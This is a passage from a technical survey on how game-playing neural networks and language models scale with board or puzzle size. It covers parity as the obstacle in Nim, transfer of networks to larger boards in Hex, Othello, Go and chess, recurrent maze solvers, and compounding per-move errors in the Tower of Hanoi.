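Always predicting a win would be right for 92.5% of six-heap positions and 93.6% of seven-heap positions. The networks scored much lower on 10,000 randomly sampled positions at each size, but an uninformed network could easily score this low. During a self-play game, the turn alternates between the eventual winner and the eventual loser, so about half the training labels are wins. If the network can't tell the two apart, its best output is close to zero, and the sign of that output is more or less arbitrary. A small upward shift in all its outputs could then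 raise its accuracy from 50% to over 90% without any learning about Nim.

Separate accuracy figures for won and lost positions would avoid this problem. Without them, the policy results are better evidence than the value results of failure on seven heaps, and the fall from 90% to 60% to 50% does not reliably measure how quickly skill declines.

### The lookup table and the game without parity

Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments, both on five heaps, to find out whether the networks or the self-play method caused the failure. In one, they replaced the networks with a lookup table that stored a separate policy and value for every position. Such a table can represent perfect play, but it can't generalise, because learning about one position changes nothing for any other. With all other settings unchanged, the table's preferred move was right in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the policy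 network's accuracy.

The comparison shows that on five heaps, self-play and search produce enough information to find most of the winning moves, but that the network fails to learn from it. It also implies that the network's own accuracy was only about 40% even on this smallest board, so it was already low before the decline towards seven heaps.

In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. One player owned the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other owned those of 3 and 7. A player with no counters left on their turn loses, so both should take one counter at a time to make their counters last. The network learned this within ten iterations. In one position where the owner of three heaps was to move, it gave a combined 93% to the three moves that take a single counter.

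Zhou and Riis conclude that the main obstacle is parity, not their encoding of the board. The experiment makes a serious bug unlikely, but the altered game is also easier in other ways. "Take one counter" is good advice in every position, and an agent can follow it without knowing how large any heap is. A fairer control would be a game where the best move depends on the whole board, but not through parity. Without one, the result can't show whether the difficulty is specific to parity or common to any rule that needs an exact reading of the position.

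### A threshold or a steep cost?

Neither control covered seven heaps, where learning failed most completely. A lookup table would probably do badly there too, because the agent had so little experience of each position. Zhou and Riis collected 100 games of self-play, apparently in each iteration, which would give 50,000 games in all. (With only 100 games altogether, the five-heap table would have been trained on about 1,000 positions, too few to learn 80% of 3,840.) They also give the average length of a game between random players, so we can roughly estimate how often training visited each position.

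| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a random game | 10 moves | 13 moves | 16 moves |
| Positions seen in 50,000 games | 500,000 | 650,000 | 800,000 |
| Average visits per possible position | 130 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Search simulations per possible position | 6,500 | 850 | 120 |

The averages overstate performance on the larger boards. Every game began from the same position, so training visited the openings thousands of times but probably never reached many of the seven-heap positions.

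From five heaps to seven, the total number of search simulations rose about threefold while the number of positions rose 168-fold. This is close to a fixed-budget comparison, which in Hex can make a smooth law look like a collapse, and the same could be happening here. A learner that only memorises and needs about 130 visits to each position would need 50,000 games on five heaps, about 460,000 on six and 5.2 million on seven. If games keep getting longer by three moves per heap, it would need about 70 million on eight. The number of games needed grows by a factor of about 9, then 11, then 13, which is a very steep and accelerating rise but has no sudden change at any particular number of heaps. With 50,000 games at each size, this learner would do well on five heaps and badly on seven.

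The experiment therefore doesn't establish a break. It covers only three sizes, with one training budget for each. Zhou and Riis say that adjusting the settings did not solve the problem, but they acknowledge that they did not search the settings exhaustively. They also say they were not trying to prove that AlphaZero-style agents cannot master Nim.

As in Hex, a larger training budget would help distinguish the two interpretations by showing whether the failure moves to eight or nine heaps or stays at seven. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

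The compute needed for perfect play in Hex grows far more slowly than the number of positions. In Nim, even if the compute grows smoothly, the results are consistent with it growing about as fast as the number of positions, as one would expect from an agent that mostly memorises.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Suppose a learner has to find the parity of seven bits and can see six of them. If the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then so is the parity, and the six visible bits don't help. Partial information is more useful in most games. A player who can see most of a Go board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead, and a network can improve gradually as it learns more of the relevant features.

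Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, expresses this with Fourier analysis. Take a string of bits x and a set S of positions in the string, and define

$$\chi_S(x) = (-1)^{\sum_{i \in S} x_i}$$

This is +1 if the bits in S contain an even number of ones and −1 if they contain an odd number. For any two different sets S and T, the average over all strings is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_T(x)\right] = 0$$

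The product of the two functions depends on the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the sets, and that parity is odd for half of all strings. So if the right answer is the parity of 20 bits, nothing computed from only 19 of them correlates with it, including their parity. Training changes a network in small steps, each meant to reduce its error. Learning part of the rule does not reduce the error, so early in training there is little to indicate which changes lead toward the full rule.

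The equation holds when all strings are equally likely, but in self-play some positions come up more often than others. Late positions with one or two small heaps are common and easy to learn, and an agent could in principle use what it learns from them to evaluate harder positions. This may be how the agent made progress on five heaps.

Memorisation becomes hopeless as strings get longer, because each extra bit doubles the number of combinations, from 128 for seven bits to about 34 million for 25. String length also depends on how the board is encoded. If heap sizes are written in binary, the lowest digit of the nim-sum on seven heaps is the parity of seven bits. Zhou and Riis used one symbol per counter, so their network had to find the parity of 49 symbols to get the same digit. Legal boards use only a small fraction of the possible strings, because the heap sizes determine the symbols,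 but a binary encoding might still have let the network handle more heaps before it failed.

Self-play adds wrong labels to these difficulties. The value network learns from who won each game, and when both sides play badly, the winner is often not the player who had the theoretically won position. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis had found that a modest rate of wrong labels was enough to reduce a network to guessing the parity of moderately long strings. Riis gives a formula for a simplified case. If each of L steps independently flips a result with probability ε, the final result is still correct with probability

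$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)^L}{2}$$

If each of 50 steps independently has a 1% chance of flipping the outcome, the chance that the outcome is unchanged at the end is about 68%. With a 5% chance of a flip at each step, it is barely above one-half. The formula illustrates how quickly small errors can accumulate, though it doesn't describe Nim exactly, because a bad move doesn't always change who wins.

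These problems reinforce one another. On seven heaps, 100 simulations allow only about two per opening move, so the search depends heavily on the networks. If the networks' predictions are uninformative, the search returns moves hardly better than random, the game results remain noisy, and the next network learns little from them.

### The circuit-complexity argument

Riis also asks whether a network could represent perfect play in Nim at all, leaving training aside. The argument uses AC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and at most polynomially many gates in the length of the input. A theorem from the 1980s shows that no such family of circuits computes parity for inputs of every length.

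A restricted kind of neural network is no more powerful than these circuits. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on when the total reaches a threshold. All weights and thresholds are multiples of 1/D no greater than W/D, where D and W stay fixed as the input grows. Weights are never negative, though a unit can use the opposite of an input. Since every nonzero weight is at least 1/D and no threshold exceeds W/D, whenever a unit is on, some group of at most W active inputs is enough to switch it on. A list of all such groups can therefore replace the unit. For m inputs, the list has at most on the order of m to the power W entries, which is polynomial because W is fixed. Replacing every unit in this way turns a network with a fixed number of layers into an AC⁰ circuit.

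Riis shows that playing Nim perfectly requires computing parity. As in the champion example, the board in the proof has one heap of two counters and m other heaps that each hold one counter or none. The only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of two if the number of ones is even, and one counter if it is odd. A network that always finds this move has therefore computed the parity of m bits. So no family of these restricted networks can play perfectly from every position on boards of every size.

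The theorem doesn't explain the failure on seven heaps. Like the complexity results for Hex and Go, it gives no size at which play must fail, since a large enough network can store the answers for any one board. It also doesn't apply to many ordinary networks. If a unit's threshold may grow with the number of inputs, as it must for a unit that detects a majority, a fixed number of layers can compute parity. Riis says explicitly that AC⁰ does not determine what networks can learn in practice.

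The agent that failed on seven heaps used an LSTM, which avoids this restriction because it reads the board symbol by symbol and so takes more steps on larger boards. Zhou and Riis chose it partly because it can in theory compute parity. The obstacle was therefore learning the rule rather than representing it.

### Three ways round the barrier

Riis describes three ways to give a simple network the extra information or time it needs. One is to show it the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, where the nim-sum is zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to a 4. In binary, 5 is 101 and 4 is 100, so the opponent has flipped the 1s digit. The player can restore the nim-sum to zero by flipping the same digit in another heap, for example by reducing the 3 to a 2. The player can identify that digit by looking only at the heap that changed,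 without counting across the whole board. But this method works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so it doesn't supply the first winning move.

Riis tested this on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, encoded in binary. The networks learned from a million examples with correct answers, not from self-play. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move in about 8% of test cases throughout training, close to the 1 in 15 chance of guessing the nim-sum. Noise and one-symbol-per-counter input can't explain this failure, since the labels were correct and the encoding was compact. This result supports the view that parity itself is hard for such a network to learn, at least with that amount of data.

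The network that also saw the previous position reached 54% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, stayed near that level for a while and then rose sharply, to 88% after 45 passes and over 99.99% by the end. A winning move has to make the correct change to all four binary digits of the nim-sum. After 23 passes, the network got the upper three digits right almost every time, and nearly all its mistakes had only the lowest digit wrong. With credit for each correct digit, it would have scored about 88% at that point instead of 54%. Even so, the improvement on the lowest digit came late, and Riis doesn't know why. These results come from a single training run, so the timing may vary.

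A different approach keeps the single position but plays several practice games from it, each with a fixed, very simple policy. In the basic version, both players always take one counter, so the game lasts as many moves as there are counters, and whether the first player wins gives the lowest digit of the nim-sum. In the other versions, they take two, four or eight counters from a heap whenever they can, and one counter otherwise. Comparing the result of each of these games with that of the basic version gives another digit. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the games go as follows.

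| Counters taken when possible | Length of game | Winner | Digit of the nim-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 moves | First player | 1s digit is 1 |
| 2 | 15 moves | First player | 2s digit is 0 |
| 4 | 13 moves | First player | 4s digit is 0 |
| 8 | 18 moves | Second player | 8s digit is 1 |

Each digit is 0 if its game has the same winner as the basic version and 1 otherwise. Together the four games give 1001, which is binary for 9, the correct nim-sum. Each step of each game is trivial, and playing the games to the end computes the parity.

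Riis trained a network to imitate these four policies on 20 heaps. Using all four, the network correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost, compared with 77% using only the basic policy. The network was less accurate than this suggests, because the games for two of the policies ended with the wrong winner about a quarter of the time. A position counts as won if the first player wins any of the games, so these errors need not change the classification.

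The remaining method is recurrence, in which the network reads one heap at a time and keeps a running nim-sum. For the same five heaps, the running value is 1, then 2, 7, 0 and finally 9. Each update is simple, but more heaps require more updates. The network can then read the heaps again to find one it can reduce to make the nim-sum zero. John Schulman had earlier suggested feeding Nim heaps to a recurrent network in this way. Riis proves that suitable recurrent networks exist but does not train any, and the results of Zhou and Riis suggest that an LSTM may not learn the method through self-play.

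Riis doesn't show that self-play can discover any of the three methods. Zhou and Riis argue that the difficulty naturally extends to all impartial games, because every such game translates into Nim. Riis is more cautious in the later paper, pointing out that not every impartial game involves a large parity problem, and that in some games, finding the equivalent Nim heap is itself very hard.

### Language models playing Nim

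Large language models don't need to discover the nim-sum by self-play, because the rule appears in many texts they could have learned from. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine models on heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, with 100 games against each of three opponents. In the version tested, the player who takes the last counter loses. The strategy is the same as in ordinary Nim until a move would leave only heaps of one. The player should then leave an odd number of them.

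GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, the three strongest models, played optimally. The starting nim-sum is zero, so the player who moves second can force a win. Against a perfect opponent, each of these models won all 50 games in which it moved second. Some smaller models made mistakes. GPT-5 nano, for example, chose an optimal move 95.5% of the time and won 44 of its 50 winnable games.

Rada and Lisý also disguised the game, for example by replacing the heaps with light bulbs that players dim, or by having players add counters up to a fixed target. The strongest models still played optimally or nearly so. They often identified the game as Nim, so they may have been applying a memorised strategy. In the version with added counters, however, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 played almost perfectly even though only about three-quarters of their reasoning summaries mentioned Nim.

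The models wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before each move. This lets a model work out the nim-sum one heap at a time and keep the intermediate results in its text, much like the recurrent method. The same three models lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a tree-search program of moderate strength. AlphaZero-style agents show the opposite pattern, reaching perfect play in Connect Four but struggling with Nim. A game's difficulty evidently depends on how the player learns and computes, as well as on the rules.

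The board in this test has 384 positions, a tenth as many as the smallest board Zhou and Riis used. Rada and Lisý did not vary the number of heaps, so their results don't show whether the models would still play perfectly on seven heaps or on 20.

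## Training on small boards and playing on larger ones

The Hex and Nim experiments trained a new agent for every size, whereas size transfer tests one trained agent on larger boards. If it plays worse on them, one reason may be that its network cannot carry information across a wider board. The larger boards may also contain patterns that did not fit on the training boards, or have too many moves for a search of the same size.

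### Networks that fit a board of any size

A fully connected network can't even start on a new board. Its first layer has separate weights for every cell, so one of Jones's 5×5 networks has inputs for 25 cells and no place for the other 56 cells of a 9×9 board. A convolutional layer avoids this problem by computing each cell's new value from that cell and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere:

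$$h'_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\ b + \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{c=-1}^{1} W_{a,c}\, h_{i+a,\,j+c}\Big)$$

Here h holds the values from the previous layer, W holds the nine weights and b is a constant. Real networks compute many such values for each cell. The formula does not depend on the width of the board. If the last layer gives each cell one number, the network can turn those numbers into move probabilities on a board of any size. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) used networks of this type. Its Hex networks all have 222,464 parameters, whether the board is 7×7 or 19×19.

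The value estimate is harder because it has to be one number for the whole board. The usual solution is global pooling, which takes the average or the maximum over all cells. Averaging weakens a local signal as the board grows. Suppose one cell carries a signal of 1 that decides the game, and every other cell carries 0. The average is 1/25 on a 5×5 board and 1/361 on a 19×19 board, so a network trained on the small board would barely react to the same signal on the large one. The maximum is 1 on both. The Go program KataGo (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*) uses the average, the average scaled by the board's width, and the maximum.

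Another limit is how far information travels through the network. A layer with 3×3 filters passes information one cell in each direction, so in a network with six such layers, the output at every cell of a 5×5 board depends on the whole board. On a 19×19 board, the output at the middle cell depends on only a 13×13 window, which contains no edge. Such a window never occurs in training, because every cell of a 5×5 board lies within two cells of an edge. More layers widen the window, and the networks that Soemers and colleagues used have about 60, more than enough to cross the largest board. KataGo instead applies global pooling in some of its middle layers, which lets distant parts of the board affect each other directly. Wu notes that strong players prefer simple moves when they are ahead and complicated ones when they are behind, and a network can't do that if each part of it receives information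 from only a small region.

### Othello and Gomoku on boards up to 20×20

In *Train on Small, Play the Large*, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021) replaced AlphaZero's convolutional network with a graph neural network. Their agent, ScalableAlphaZero, treats each square as a node and connects it to its horizontal and vertical neighbours. Each layer updates every node using the nodes connected to it. With only three layers, information would travel at most three squares, so they added a node connected to every square. Any square can then influence any other in two layers, but only through the added node, which summarises the whole board.

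When the agent's search reaches a new position on an n×n board, it also runs the network on about n/2 large, randomly chosen pieces of the graph and combines the resulting move probabilities with those from the full board. This is meant to reduce the network's errors.

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv trained the Othello agent for three days on boards from 5×5 to 8×8, and the Gomoku agent for two and a half days on boards up to 9×9. Without further training, they then tested both on much larger boards against two opponents. The first was a greedy program that picks moves by maximising its lead in stones in Othello and by comparing the longest lines in Gomoku. The second was a standard AlphaZero agent trained on the large board itself for about ten times as long. The table gives average scores.

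| Agent | Greedy, Othello 16×16 | Greedy, Gomoku 17×17 | AlphaZero, Othello 16×16 | AlphaZero, Othello 20×20 | AlphaZero, Gomoku 17×17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 85% | 80% | 54% | 84% | 100% |
| Full board only | 78% | 73% | 41% | 72% | 100% |
| Sampled parts only | 65% | 31% | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Small convolutional network applied to sub-boards | not in table | not in table | 10% | 33% | 74% |
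| Same graph agent, trained on the large board for three days | 32% | 34% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The complete agent won more than 75% of its games against the greedy program at every size tested, up to 20×20, so its curves show no abrupt change. The Othello agent did best at a size outside its training range. The agents that used only parts of the board lost the most as the board grew, which Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv attribute to long-range relations that a local view misses. Combining sampled parts with the full board, however, raised the score against AlphaZero on 16×16 Othello from 41% to 54%.

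They also examined the network's internal values for moves in artificial Othello positions, on boards from 6×6 to 350×350. Each position had one obviously good corner move and one obviously bad one. With a few exceptions, the values for the two moves remained clearly different. These boards went far beyond the sizes used in matches, but an agent needs to recognise more than one easy pattern to play well.

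A steady score against the greedy program is weak evidence of steady skill. The greedy program may also play worse on a larger board, so both players could be further from perfect play while the score stayed the same. The results against AlphaZero are even harder to interpret. From 16×16 to 20×20 Othello, the agent's score rises from 54% to 84%, a gain of about 260 Elo points. The agent is unlikely to have improved that much on a board further from its training sizes. AlphaZero probably learned less of the larger game in the time it had.

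That opponent was also weaker than an AlphaZero with ample computing power would be. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv gave it a shallow network because their computing power was limited, and it needed four to five days of training to match the greedy program. On 19×19 Gomoku it played poorly against every agent. The comparison supports their practical claim that when computing power is scarce, training on small boards can be a better use of it than training on the large board, but it doesn't measure how much strength the small-board agent loses as the board grows.

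### When the opponents change with the board

Soemers and colleagues published win rates for every pair of board sizes, which makes the same problem easier to see. They trained one network per size for 20 hours on identical hardware. Each network then played 300 games on every other size against the network trained on that size, and both used the same number of search simulations. In Hex, the network playing on a size it wasn't trained on won the following share of its games:

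| Trained on | On 7×7 | On 9×9 | On 11×11 | On 13×13 | On 19×19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | – | 38% | 15% | 77% | 92% |
| 9×9 | 22% | – | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 11×11 | 20% | 30% | – | 100% | 100% |
| 13×13 | 5% | 1% | 0% | – | 100% |
| 19×19 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

The 7×7 network's win rate falls to 15% on 11×11 and jumps to 77% on 13×13. Its weights are the same throughout, so the jump must come largely from its opponents. Larger boards make each game longer and each network evaluation slower, so networks trained on them completed fewer rounds of training in their 20 hours. The 13×13 network lost every 13×13 game against the networks trained on 9×9 and 11×11.

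When agents are trained from scratch, their performance changes abruptly between 11×11 and 13×13. The same jump appears in Diagonal Hex, a variant with a different rule for connecting cells, so a single unlucky training run is unlikely to explain it. The fixed training budget of twenty hours is a more likely explanation. In Jones's Hex law, the compute at which learning starts rises with board size. Twenty hours may have been enough for learning to start on 11×11 but not on 13×13, which would produce the jump without any break in the law.

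Other games in the same study show gradual loss more clearly. One is Yavalath, a game on a hexagonal board in which a line of four wins and a line of three loses. The figures below give the scores of two networks, trained on boards with sides of three and four cells, as Elo differences from the local opponent.

| Side of board | Score of side-3 network | Elo difference | Score of side-4 network | Elo difference |
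|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.8% | −370 | – | – |
| 5 | 4.3% | −540 | 29.8% | −150 |
| 6 | 1.7% | −710 | 15.3% | −300 |
| 7 | 0.7% | −870 | 7.7% | −430 |
| 8 | 0.3% | −990 | 4.3% | −540 |

The side-3 network's Elo rating falls gradually, by about 170 points per step at first and slightly less later, though its near-zero scores from side 6 onwards could look like a collapse. A straight line through its first three ratings predicts −880 and −1,050 for the last two, close to the actual −870 and −990. Those last two ratings are very uncertain, because the network scored only two points and one point out of 300, and the local opponents may again have become weaker. Still, nothing in either column suggests an abrupt change.

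The failure is more severe in Breakthrough, a game in which players race to get a piece to the far side. A network trained on 6×6 lost all 300 of its games on 8×8 against a network trained there for 20 hours, which puts it at least about 800 Elo points behind. After 20 hours of further training on 8×8, it won 87% of its games against the same opponent. Both networks had then trained equally long on 8×8, so the earlier training on the small board must have helped. An agent that wins no games on a larger board may therefore have already learned much of what it needs to play there after a little retraining.

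### From 5×5 chess to the full board

Chess needs a different network because a move has both a starting square and a destination. Rigaux and Kashima (2024), in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, connect two squares whenever some piece could move between them, and their network assigns a probability to each connection instead of each square. The 5×5 board has 455 connections and the 8×8 board has 1,858. This design also shortens distances. Any two squares are at most two connections apart, whatever the board's size, because a rook on an empty board can reach any square in at most two moves.

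A network with ten blocks of layers was trained on 5×5 chess for a little over two days and rated on the full 8×8 board at several stages. Before it had seen any 8×8 position, its Elo rating was 807 ± 46. Its rating jumped to 1,181 after a couple of rounds of training on 8×8 and reached 1,876 after 100 rounds. A scaled-down AlphaZero trained only on 8×8 chess reached 667 after 500 rounds, but it had just five blocks and little tuning, so the comparison overstates the transferred network's advantage.

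By the Elo formula, the gap between 807 and 1,876 means that the network fresh from the 5×5 board would score about 0.2% against its later version. One of the earlier version's published games offers a hint about what it lacked. On move 14 it seems to have undervalued a knight, and Rigaux and Kashima suggest this is because knights are hard to use on a 5×5 board. The network could process the larger board, but it valued the knight as it would on the small one. Castling was also new to it, because the 5×5 game has none.

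The experiment used only two board sizes and one training run per model, so it can't show whether performance drops smoothly as boards get larger. A similar network with half as many blocks, trained on 8×8 from the start, did about as well with roughly the same number of rounds and computing time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that knowledge carries over to the larger board than that training on the smaller board first saves compute.

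Oppenhuis (2025) tested this saving in a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Curriculum Learning in the game of Go*. He trained networks on 5×5 Go for three hours, copied their convolutional layers into networks for 7×7 and 9×9, and trained those for another 24 hours. The output layers depended on board size, so he had to reset them to random weights.

| Board | Network | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
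|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | From scratch | 11% | 49% | 25% | 83% |
| 7×7 | Copied from 5×5 | 58% | 86% | 39% | 54% |
| 9×9 | From scratch | 10% | 16% | 6% | 69% |
| 9×9 | Copied from 5×5 | 34% | 82% | 40% | 77% |

These are win rates in tournaments between checkpoints. The 1-hour and 3-hour networks played in one tournament and the 12-hour and 24-hour networks in another, so the third column is not comparable with the second. Copying gave a clear early advantage, but the advantage is smaller if the three hours of training on 5×5 are included. After one hour on 7×7, a copied network had trained for four hours in total and won 58%, against 49% for the network trained from scratch for three hours. By 24 hours, the 7×7 network trained from scratch was well ahead, and Oppenhuis suggests that the copied ones may have been stuck with strategies learned on the small board.

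He had the resources for only one run per network, and the 7×7 and 9×9 networks were still improving when training stopped. A larger 7×7 network trained from scratch began resigning every game it could as White, and recovered only about halfway through training. Someone who saw only that run could have mistaken a training accident for an abrupt change in performance at 7×7.

### Training on several sizes at once

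KataGo trains one network on boards with widths from 9 to 19, playing some of its training games on the smaller ones. Because the network trains on every size in that range, its play on those boards doesn't test transfer to a new size. Training this way does keep the network from relying on the edges always being nearby, since it has to learn rules that hold at many sizes.

The benefit may not extend to board sizes outside the training range. One of KataGo's pooled values grows in proportion to board width, so on a 25×25 board it would take values that did not occur in training. A network can respond sensibly to such values, but its training doesn't guarantee that it will.

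*Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search* (Mehrabian, Anand and colleagues, 2023) treats constructing a graph as a single-player game. Given a number of nodes, the agent adds or removes one edge at a time, trying to end with as many edges as possible and no cycles of three or four nodes. One network learned many graph sizes together. It received each graph as a table padded with zeros up to the largest size, with a second table marking the part in use.

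AlphaZero starting from an empty graph matched the best version of the method up to about 30 nodes, then fell increasingly behind. Mehrabian and colleagues attribute this to the length of the games, which makes it hard to explore and to work out which early moves mattered. Their best graph with 96 nodes has 411 edges, and they allowed 434 moves at that size, so an agent starting with no edges would have only about 23 moves beyond the 411 needed to build that graph.

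Starting each game from a good graph with one to four fewer nodes fixed much of this decline, and thirty moves per game were then enough. AlphaZero then equalled a strong conventional search method at 41 of the 47 sizes from 54 to 100 nodes, and its graphs had one edge fewer at the other six. The network had trained on the larger sizes from the start, so unfamiliar sizes can't explain the original decline. The sharp bend in the performance curve near 30 nodes also resembles the one at perfect play in Hex, since no score can exceed that of the best possible graph.

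### Recurrent networks that can take more steps

The networks described so far pass a position through the same number of layers whatever the size of the board. A recurrent network applies one group of layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a larger problem without new weights. If each step carries information four cells, tracing a 40-cell path through a maze takes at least ten steps, and tracing a 1,000-cell path takes at least 250.

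In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that recurrent networks trained on small mazes could solve larger ones if they ran for more steps than in training. But their answers got worse if they ran for too long. Bansal and colleagues named this failure "overthinking" in 2022 and proposed two remedies. They fed the original maze back into the network at every step, so that it always had access to the problem. They also trained the network to improve partly finished solutions from varying points in the process, which discouraged it from learning behaviour specific to particular steps.

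With both changes, a network trained only on 9×9 mazes could solve 59×59 mazes. The same approach let networks trained on 32-bit strings handle 512-bit strings in a running parity task, where the network reports the parity of the string so far after each bit. The Nim agents failed at parity, but they learned from self-play, which supplies only the result of each game. These networks were trained with the correct answer at every position in the string.

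Later research qualifies the idea that such networks have learned a general method. Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that networks did better on harder problems if they settled on the same answer from any starting state. In 2024, Knutson and colleagues found that networks that coped with much larger mazes failed on some that differed in other ways, such as by containing loops. Training on more varied mazes fixed some of these failures but did not improve performance on larger mazes.

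Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, is closer to game play because the agent has to choose a sequence of moves. Guez and colleagues reported in 2019 that a recurrent agent solved more levels if it could run for extra steps before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues reproduced this in 2024 with a network of 1.29 million parameters. In difficult positions, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute. It could only accept 10×10 levels, so they altered it after training to accept any size, and it then solved some hard levels that were much larger.

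### Gradual loss and sudden failure

When a network can trace paths only up to a fixed length, whether its performance falls gradually or abruptly as mazes grow also depends on how path lengths are distributed. Suppose the limit is 100 cells, and path lengths in mazes of each size are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. As the maximum rises from 80 to 120, 160 and 200 cells, the share of failures rises from 0 to 17%, 38% and 50%. If every path has the maximum length instead, the network solves every maze when the maximum is 80 cells and none when it is 120.

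Most board games are closer to the first case, because the best move often depends on a local fight that looks the same on a board of any size. An agent that misjudges the few positions where distant parts of the board matter loses some games but wins others. In Nim, the correct move usually depends on every heap, so an agent that can't process an additional heap is likely to choose the wrong move in almost every position.

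Unfamiliar positions can cause failure even when the board stays the same size. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) trained AlphaZero on a 7×7 game of four in a row with one blocked square in the centre. The first player can always win, and the agent learned to do so. When they moved the blocked square one step diagonally, the agent no longer won as first player, while conventional search programs still did. More search did not fix this in some of the new positions, but training with at least two different blocked squares helped. Researchers can use the same checks when an agent fails on a larger board. If more search or more recurrent steps move the failure to a larger size, the agent was short of computation. If only new training positions help, it had probably learned something that was true only on the boards it was trained on.

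## Language models on puzzles of growing size

Researchers don't retrain a language model for each puzzle size, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a training budget that was too small for the larger puzzles, as it could in Hex and Nim. But larger puzzles need longer answers, and a single wrong move can make an answer fail. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the leading reasoning models failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. Critics soon replied that the tests were at fault.

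### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size depends on a single number N. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and cannot put a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers stand in a row with one gap and must swap sides. Each can only slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges N stacked blocks. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves in Hanoi and (N + 1)² − 1 in Checker Jumping, and grows roughly in proportion to N in the other two.

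A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model that answers directly. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size. A simulator played through every answer and counted it as correct only if all the moves were legal and the last one reached the goal, though the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

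On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored about zero. Accuracy collapsed at about eight discs in Tower of Hanoi, four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping, and three pairs in River Crossing.

The models reasoned more as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was close to collapsing. They then reasoned less, even though most answers were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles it found the solution late, and on the hardest it never found one. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models face a fundamental limit as problems grow.

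### How constant accuracy can look like a collapse

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever the number of discs, and never corrects a mistake. If its errors are independent, its chance of solving an N-disc puzzle is

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^N - 1}$$

| Discs | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
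| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

Per-step accuracy, the chance that one move is correct, is the same throughout each column. Adding a disc roughly squares the chance of success, because the longer solution contains the shorter one twice, plus one move. Squaring 97% lowers it only to 94%, but squaring 28% lowers it to 8%. All-or-nothing scoring is also at issue in the dispute over emergent abilities, but here the answer gets longer while the model stays the same. Making errors ten times rarer only moves the drop up by about 3.3 discs, since 2 to the power 3.3 is about ten.

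DeepSeek-R1's results fit this account fairly well. It solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles and none with nine. The eight-disc puzzle takes 255 moves, so that score implies a per-step accuracy of 99.3%, which predicts success rates of 43% at seven discs and 3% at nine. A model with a 3% success rate would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time, so the score of zero at nine discs is consistent with the prediction.

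Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that the collapse comes from the random choices a model makes as it writes. Language models normally draw each token at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, R1 always took the most probable token, and it failed at eight discs, one size earlier than with random sampling.

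This shows that random sampling is not the only source of mistakes, but it doesn't rule out compounding errors, because the most probable token can be wrong. The test will also show an abrupt drop even if the model's underlying accuracy declines gradually. Each number of discs has only one starting position, so at temperature zero the model should give practically the same answer every time and score either 0% or 100% at each size.

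A constant per-step accuracy fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results less well. Its score was nearly perfect at five discs and about zero at eight or more. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its per-step accuracy at five discs was about 99.8%, which predicts a score of 66% at eight discs. The paper puts the typical first error at eight discs at about move 40 in one place and move 50 in another, which implies roughly one error every 45 moves. Compounding makes the decline look more sudden than it is, but the model's error rate per move also rose at least tenfold between five and eight discs.

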